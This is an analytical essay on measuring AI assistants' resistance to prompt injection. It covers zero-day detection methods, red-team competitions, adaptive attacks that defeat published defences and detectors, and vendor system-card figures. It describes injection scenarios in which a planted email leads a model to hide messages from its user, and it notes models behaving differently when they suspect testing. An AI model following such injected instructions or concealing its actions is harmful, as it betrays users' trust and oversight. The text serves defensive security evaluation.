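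Bilge and Dumitras (2013), in *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks*, describe the method. The antivirus company Symantec had been collecting reports on program files that consenting customers downloaded, whether or not anyone suspected the files at the time. By the time of the study, the archive covered about 300 million different files on 11 million computers. The search had four steps:

1. List publicly known vulnerabilities and find the names of viruses and worms that exploited each one.
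2. Look up those names in Symantec's antivirus records to get the digital fingerprint of each malicious file.
3. Search the archive of downloads for the earliest appearance of each fingerprint.
4. Compare that date with the date when the vulnerability became public. An earlier download meant a zero-day attack.

The search found 18 vulnerabilities, 11 of which had not previously been known as zero-days. The attacks had gone on for between 19 days and 30 months. Bilge and Dumitras caution that the attacks may have gone on longer, because they could have begun before the archive did.

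The public had not known about 11 of the 18 zero-days, which gives a rough miss rate of 61% for ordinary software. At that rate, silence would lower the probability of exploitation from the same starting estimate of 20% to about 13%. The true miss rate was probably higher, because the 18 include only attacks that left a file Symantec eventually recognised.

Most of the attacks were small, with 15 of the 18 vulnerabilities affecting fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers. But large attacks weren't always discovered quickly. The Conficker worm infected about 370,000 machines over more than two months before anyone detected it.

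As of early December 2026, no vendor appears to have published a comparable search for an AI assistant. The nearest equivalent is Microsoft's search of email traffic for links that plant recommendations, which couldn't show whether anyone had stolen data.

The software study would be hard to repeat for assistants because it relied on fingerprints, which identify exact copies of a file. Attackers often reused the same file on many machines, but someone attacking an assistant can have a language model reword the email for each victim. Even in the original study, the method missed about eight known zero-days a year. These involved attacks through websites, files that changed from copy to copy, attacks that didn't use a program file, and attacks on chosen targets. A malicious email to an assistant could fall into several of these groups.

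Symantec's archive covered machines at thousands of organisations, and Symantec was independent of the companies whose software it monitored. With hosted assistants, usually only the vendor has a comparable view across customers, so a search would require the vendor to investigate its own product and publish the result.

Outside sensors also monitor activity aimed at ordinary software. GreyNoise's *Threat Insights* reports that the company's internet sensors recorded eight surges of activity aimed at Cisco equipment before Cisco announced a critical flaw, the earliest 39 days ahead. Over 103 days, GreyNoise counted 104 surges aimed at makers of network equipment, 68 of which came before a new CVE record for the same maker. Some of those matches could be coincidences, since large makers publish new records often. The sensors may still give outsiders early warning, but they can't detect emails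 inside a company's mailboxes.

### Why large thefts tend to come out

The lack of reported attacks on assistants could also mostly reflect a real lack of attacks. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, ranks prompt injection first on its 2026 list of risks in language-model applications, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports a relatively low number of recorded incidents. RockCyber ranks prompt injection twelfth in the public incident record. The gap between the rankings could mean that people miss most of the attacks, or that experts rank the risk by what researchers have demonstrated rather than by what criminals do.

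Criminals usually have to use what they steal. They may demand payment from the victim, sell the data or log in with stolen passwords, and each of these gives somebody outside the assistant a chance to notice. A blind spot in the vendor's logs therefore would not hide the whole campaign. For example, nobody needed to inspect a chat to discover the theft of Drift's keys.

Attacks that take control of something are especially hard to hide. Creative Collaboration's *This Copilot vulnerability could expose emails, 2FA codes, and other sensitive data* (2026) reports that in June 2026 attackers tricked Meta's AI support assistant into giving them access to some of the largest accounts on Instagram. Someone who loses control of an account with millions of followers is likely to notice quickly and complain publicly.

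Criminals may also have easier options than attacking a hosted assistant. They can send a fake login page, buy stolen passwords or attack servers with known flaws, as they did with Langflow. Google searched the web and found little sign that attackers were using published data-theft prompts at scale.

Evidence from ordinary software supports this view. Bilge and Dumitras found that once a zero-day became public, between 183 and 85,000 more variants of the malicious files appeared each day. Most attackers seem to wait until someone else finds and publishes a flaw, and by then it is usually too late to use it against a hosted assistant.

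However, a theft can become public without anyone connecting it to the assistant. Suppose an attacker uses Copilot to copy a password from an employee's mailbox and logs in with it three weeks later. The company may discover the login but blame a fake login page, a much more common cause, which would leave the assistant's record clean. For the formula to describe that record, d has to be the chance that somebody notices the assistant's part in the attack, which may be much lower than the chance that somebody notices the damage.

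### Which attacks silence counts against

Suppose each theft has a 0.1% chance of becoming public and being traced to the assistant, independently of the others. A criminal group that robs 10,000 users would have about a 1 in 22,000 chance of escaping notice (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰), while a spy who emails five executives would have a 99.5% chance. Silence is therefore strong evidence that no criminal campaign of that size has happened, but almost no evidence against spying on a few people.

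The figure for the criminal group implies too much certainty, because its thefts would share a method, and whatever hid one might hide the others. But if the group demanded payment from thousands of victims, some of them would probably talk to each other or hire investigators, and the common factor would be easy to find. A group that only collected the data for later use could stay hidden much longer. Conficker also shows that a large campaign can take months to discover, so silence a week after a vendor fixes a flaw is weaker evidence that nobody exploited it than silence a year after the fix.

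Destructive attacks are the easiest to rule out. If an email had made Copilot delete files at hundreds of companies, the victims would have noticed and complained to Microsoft. Without such complaints, even a vendor that never searched its logs would have some basis for writing "no evidence of exploitation" about that kind of attack.

A lack of reported attacks is very weak evidence that no one is carrying out small attacks that target chosen people and only read their data. An undisclosed flaw in an assistant would also be most valuable for these attacks, because one mailbox can contain the terms of a merger or the name of a journalist's source. An assistant's clean record should therefore give some comfort to a shop that mainly fears mass extortion, but very little to a law firm that fears spies in one partner's mailbox.

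## Attack tests by researchers and vendors

Nobody may ever notice a theft from one partner's mailbox, but testers can find out whether such an attack would work by trying it themselves. They hide an instruction in an email, file or web page, give the assistant an ordinary task that involves reading it, and check whether the assistant follows the instruction. Because they planted the instruction, they know what to look for. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the assistant did what the attacker wanted.

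### A public competition

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which 464 people attacked 13 AI models for a share of $40,000. Gray Swan, an AI security testing company, ran it with help from government institutes and AI companies. Anthropic proposed the competition and its models did best, but participants didn't know which model they were attacking.

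In each scenario, the model was partway through a task, and the attacker controlled one piece of text the model would read. In one scenario, a user had asked for a summary of urgent emails. To succeed, the attacker had to write a fake marketing email that made the model mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

Participants made 271,588 attack attempts, and 8,648 succeeded. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes against each model accumulated at a roughly constant rate, so participants weren't running out of attacks that worked.

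Gray Swan then tried 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models. The 44 that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. An attack that works on the strongest model will therefore probably work on many other models. This is another reason to think that attackers rediscover flaws in assistants more often than flaws in conventional software.

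These rates are probably higher than a real attacker would achieve against a finished product. Participants could read the whole conversation in advance and knew which action they had to trigger, and Gray Swan asked vendors to turn off their filters. But each attack had only one turn to work, while a real attacker could continue the exchange, as in Reprompt.

### What counts as a success

An attack in this competition usually succeeded only if the model carried out the harmful action and hid it from the user. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the action in about 16% of attempts and hid it in about 53% of those, which gives its 8.5% success rate. Working backward from Claude Opus 4.5's 0.5% success rate suggests that it carried out the action in about 2% of attempts. The higher figures are more relevant to a buyer worried about data theft, because telling users that their data has been stolen does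 little to help them.

The success rate also depends on whether it is counted per attempt or per submission, because participants could try an attack several times before submitting it for judging. Successes made up 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of the 67,634 submissions.

Another measure is the share of scenarios in which at least one attack succeeded. Claude Opus 4.5 resisted 99.5% of attempts, but participants beat it in 13 of 37 scenarios (35%). They beat Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. This measure better reflects the risk from a patient attacker, who can keep trying after many failures.

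### Fixed and adaptive attacks

A fixed test reuses a list of known attacks. In an adaptive test, the attacker looks at the model's response, changes the attack and tries again, as a person would. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) showed how much adaptation matters by attacking 12 published defences, for most of which the developers had originally reported attack success rates near zero.

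| Defence | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Marking which text to trust, or repeating the user's request | as low as 1% | above 95% |
| Training the model to resist injections (Meta SecAlign) | 2% | 96% |

They also tested four detectors, programs that look for injected instructions before the model acts on them. Adaptive attacks beat three of them more than 90% of the time and the fourth 71% of the time. Many of the successful instructions looked like ordinary business text, so a detector strict enough to catch them would also have blocked harmless messages.

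The researchers used both automated attackers and a competition with more than 500 people. In a subset of the scenarios, an automated search succeeded in 69%, while the people collectively succeeded in all of them. A vendor relying only on automated tests will therefore miss some attacks, though the result doesn't show that one person outperforms one program, since hundreds of people pooled their attempts.

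Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether the defences could fail, rather than what resources an attacker would need. Their results don't show that an ordinary criminal would get past these defences, and the team still considers detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks. Most of the instructions researchers have found planted on the public web are unsophisticated.

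Some vendors have since changed how they test. Anthropic now cites the paper when it warns that fixed tests can give false reassurance. For its coding and computer-use tests, it uses Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan. Gray Swan plans to repeat its competition with new scenarios and models, so that developers can't simply train against an old list.

### Repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

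1 − (1 − p)^n

With a 1% success rate and 100 attempts, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% | over 99.9% |

Real attack attempts are rarely independent of one another. VentureBeat reports a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 operated a computer through its screen. A single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Independent attempts would have reached that level after eight. Attacks probably succeeded quickly in some scenarios and almost always failed in others.

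Suppose half of an assistant's tasks are immune to an attacker's methods, and each attempt on the other half succeeds 2% of the time. The average success rate per attempt is still 1%, but the chance of success after 100 attempts on one randomly chosen task is 0.5 × (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰), or about 43%, and more attempts can't raise it above 50%. The simple formula therefore tends to overstate what an attacker gains by repeating similar attacks on one target. It also doesn't account for an attacker who invents a new method, which may work on the tasks that seemed immune.

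Whether outcomes are independent matters less to an attacker who doesn't care which people become victims. If an email works on 1% of assistants and the attacker sends it to 1,000 people whose assistants all read it, the average number of victims is 10, even if the outcomes are related.

### Results in vendors' system cards

Vendors publish many of their test results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, covers prompt injection in unusual detail. The attacker had 10 attempts at each scenario in the browser test and 200 in the other tests. The added safeguards are programs that scan for injected instructions and, in the browser test, block dangerous actions.

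| Test of Fable 5.1 | Successful attempts | With added safeguards | Scenarios beaten | With added safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, older attacker | 9.26% | 2.05% | 31 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 56.87% | 12.80% | 38 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
| Operating a computer | 0.07% | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 2 of 14 |
| Browsing the web | 2.64% | 0% | 10 of 110 | 0 of 110 |

The two coding rows cover the same model and the same 40 scenarios. Gray Swan had trained the stronger attacker for longer and on more varied attacks, and the success rate rose sixfold. That attacker had practised on the test scenarios, which Anthropic considers much more generous to attackers than real conditions. But the older result would have looked like a measure of Fable 5.1's security, when much of it depended on the attacker used.

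The stronger attacker also reversed the ranking of Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 on coding security. The older attacker succeeded in 2.68% of attempts against Opus 5 and 9.26% against Fable 5.1. The stronger one succeeded in 90.93% of attempts against Opus 5, far more often than against Fable 5.1.

Fable 5.1 did best on a fixed list of attacks from Gray Swan's competitions. An attacker with 15 attempts from that list succeeded against it 1.0% of the time overall and 0.3% of the time in coding. The overall rate was 9.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another company, and between 24% and 53% for most of the others. The comparison is useful because the models faced the same attacks, but a model with a 0.3% rate on fixed attacks can still have a 57% rate against an attacker that adapts.

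The zero in the browser row is also limited evidence of security. Even if the 110 scenarios were a random sample of everything an attacker might try, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.7%. The sample wasn't random, because the testers reused attacks they had developed against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, without adapting them to the safeguards being tested.

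OpenAI's figures are harder to interpret. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of attacks sent directly through chat, but more often on attacks that came through tools and outside content. The direct figure is little help in judging attacks like EchoLeak, which arrive in someone else's text. NeuralTrust, an AI security company, found that the same model scored 1.000 for connectors, which link it to other services, and 0.910 for function calling, which lets it operate other software. If these scores are the share of attacks the model resisted, it failed on about 9% of the function-calling attacks.

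Scores close to 1 can make a large change look small. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI's score fell from 0.998 for GPT-5.4 to 0.963 for GPT-5.5. Expressed as failure rates, these scores are 0.2% and 3.7%, so the second rate is about 18 times as high. VentureBeat also warns against comparing 0.963 with Anthropic's 31.5% attack success rate in a browser test, because OpenAI used known attacks in one setting, while Anthropic used an adaptive attacker in 129 settings.

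OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, which it describes as much more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol. A jailbreak comes from the user, so this doesn't show that the model is better at ignoring instructions in a stranger's email.

Google gave no prompt-injection figure in its model card for Gemini 3. Gavish writes that Google simulates attacks on whole applications, such as Gmail and Docs, but the post includes no success rates. Such tests are closer to what customers use than tests of the model alone. As with CVE counts, a buyer who looked only for alarming numbers would avoid Anthropic, which published a 57% success rate for attacks on its own model, and choose a vendor that published none.

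Vendors also decide how to summarise bad results. Researchers at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, criticise Anthropic's June system card in *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. They object that Anthropic reported weaker blocking of prompt injections "quietly beneath a reassuring headline", though the card did include the detailed results.

Honest testers can make mistakes that outsiders are unlikely to catch. Gray Swan discovered that some earlier tests of Claude models "without thinking" (without a reasoning step before the answer) had left that step on. Anthropic corrected the error in the September card.

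Models may also behave differently in tests. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, was more likely than other recent Claude models to express suspicion that it was being tested. Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. If a model is more careful when it suspects a test, tests will understate how often attacks succeed.

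### The model and the product around it

The parts of an assistant other than its model can make it safer or less safe. In Anthropic's coding tests, a cybersecurity filter often redirected requests from Fable 5.1 to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the tests with the older attacker, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests. Fable 5.1 answered 369 requests itself, and no attack on those succeeded.

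The 9.26% in the table therefore mostly measures Opus 4.8, though it is still the right figure for a customer whose requests go through the same filter. The 369 requests are weaker evidence about Fable 5.1 than they seem, because the filter may have diverted the most dangerous attacks before they reached that model.

Other flaws don't involve the model's judgement. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, describes one in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension. The extension waited for the user to click before starting certain built-in tasks, but didn't check that the click was real. Another extension could fake the click and make Claude read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar. Even a model that ignored every injected instruction would have been vulnerable, because the request appeared to come from the user.

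Permissions affect the harm from a successful attack without changing the success rate. Suppose one assistant follows 1% of injected instructions but can't send anything outside the company, while another follows 0.1% but can email anyone. The second scores better, but only the second lets an attacker email the company's files to an outsider. A buyer can partly correct for this by repeating a vendor's test with the connections and permissions its own employees would use.

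### Penetration tests and certification

Companies have long paid specialists to attack their ordinary software. In a penetration test, the specialists try to break into agreed systems within a fixed period, then report what they reached and how. The report usually lists specific holes to close rather than a success rate, because many ordinary bugs work every time once someone knows how to use them. A report of no break-ins has much the same weakness as a test of an assistant in which no attack succeeds, because the testers may just have needed more time.

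Certification formally links the result to the product. Under the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating security products, a laboratory examines a specific version in a specific configuration. If the maker changes the product, the certificate doesn't cover the new version until the maker shows that the change was minor or has the product evaluated again.

Evaluators under the Common Criteria also rate the effort an attack needs, including time, expertise, equipment and knowledge of the product. An attack success rate leaves this out. A 1% success rate for someone who spent ten minutes is more worrying than a 10% rate for a team that spent a month, but the 10% would look worse in a table of percentages.

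Hosted assistants fit poorly into this system because the vendor can change the model, its instructions or its filters overnight. OpenAI published the original card for GPT-5.6 in June 2026, then updated the model and published new test results in August. After the update, the June results no longer described the model ChatGPT users had. An update can also unintentionally make an assistant less secure, as the drop from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 suggests.

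Buyers of other hosted services often ask for a SOC 2 report, in which an auditor checks a company's security controls, commonly over several months or a year. Checking over a period suits a service that keeps changing, but SOC 2 covers the company's procedures rather than the model's resistance to attack. Vendors of assistants could track that resistance over time by running the same attack test on the live product every week and publishing dated results. They would also need to add new attacks regularly, or the scores would mostly measure how well the product had adapted to the test.

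### Whether tests and public records agree

Dziemian and colleagues don't compare their ranking of models with the vendors' public records, and neither does Anthropic in its September card. A crude comparison gives conflicting answers. Attacks in the competition succeeded least often against an Anthropic model, but Anthropic had far more CVE records than OpenAI in spring 2026, which might suggest that its products were much weaker.

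Both could be accurate. The two vendors differ in what they publish, and many of Anthropic's CVE records concern the program around the model in Claude Code, while the competition tested models without most of the surrounding software.

Tests can also disagree with each other about which model is weakest. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the weakest model in the competition, but when Gray Swan tried the collected attacks on every model, Gemini failed 45% of the time, less often than Qwen3 VL at 53% or Amazon's Nova 1 Premier at 51%. A study that compared public records with a single test might therefore reach a different conclusion than it would with another test.

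A better study could work like this:

1. Choose assistants that do similar work, such as reading email and documents, and test them as sold, with their normal filters and permissions.
2. Before testing, record each vendor's fix times, including open reports, along with repeat findings like those in Copilot, the share of fixes it announces and any known attacks.
3. Give independent teams the same number of hours against each assistant, let them adapt their attacks, and keep the records from them.
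4. Rank the assistants by the share of scenarios beaten and by the hours needed for a first success, then compare those rankings with the records.
5. Repeat the tests a year later with new attacks, to see whether the original records or the original tests better predicted the new results.

Vendors would have to agree not to block the testers' accounts or patch the flaws during the test, but they shouldn't know the dates in advance, because they could tighten their filters for those weeks. If testers found a serious flaw, this agreement would leave customers exposed until the test ended. Short test periods would reduce that risk.

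The small number of major assistants is a bigger problem. Five assistants can be ranked in 120 orders. If records and tests were unrelated, their rankings would still match exactly, or differ only by a swap of two neighbours, in 5 of those 120 cases, or about 4% of the time. Weaker agreement could easily be chance.

Including 20 or 30 smaller products would help, but less than adding that many unrelated products, because many of them run on the same few models. They would also allow comparisons between assistants built on the same model. If two such assistants had very different attack success rates, the cause would probably be the filters and permissions their makers had added, and the study could check whether the maker of the safer assistant also had the better public record.
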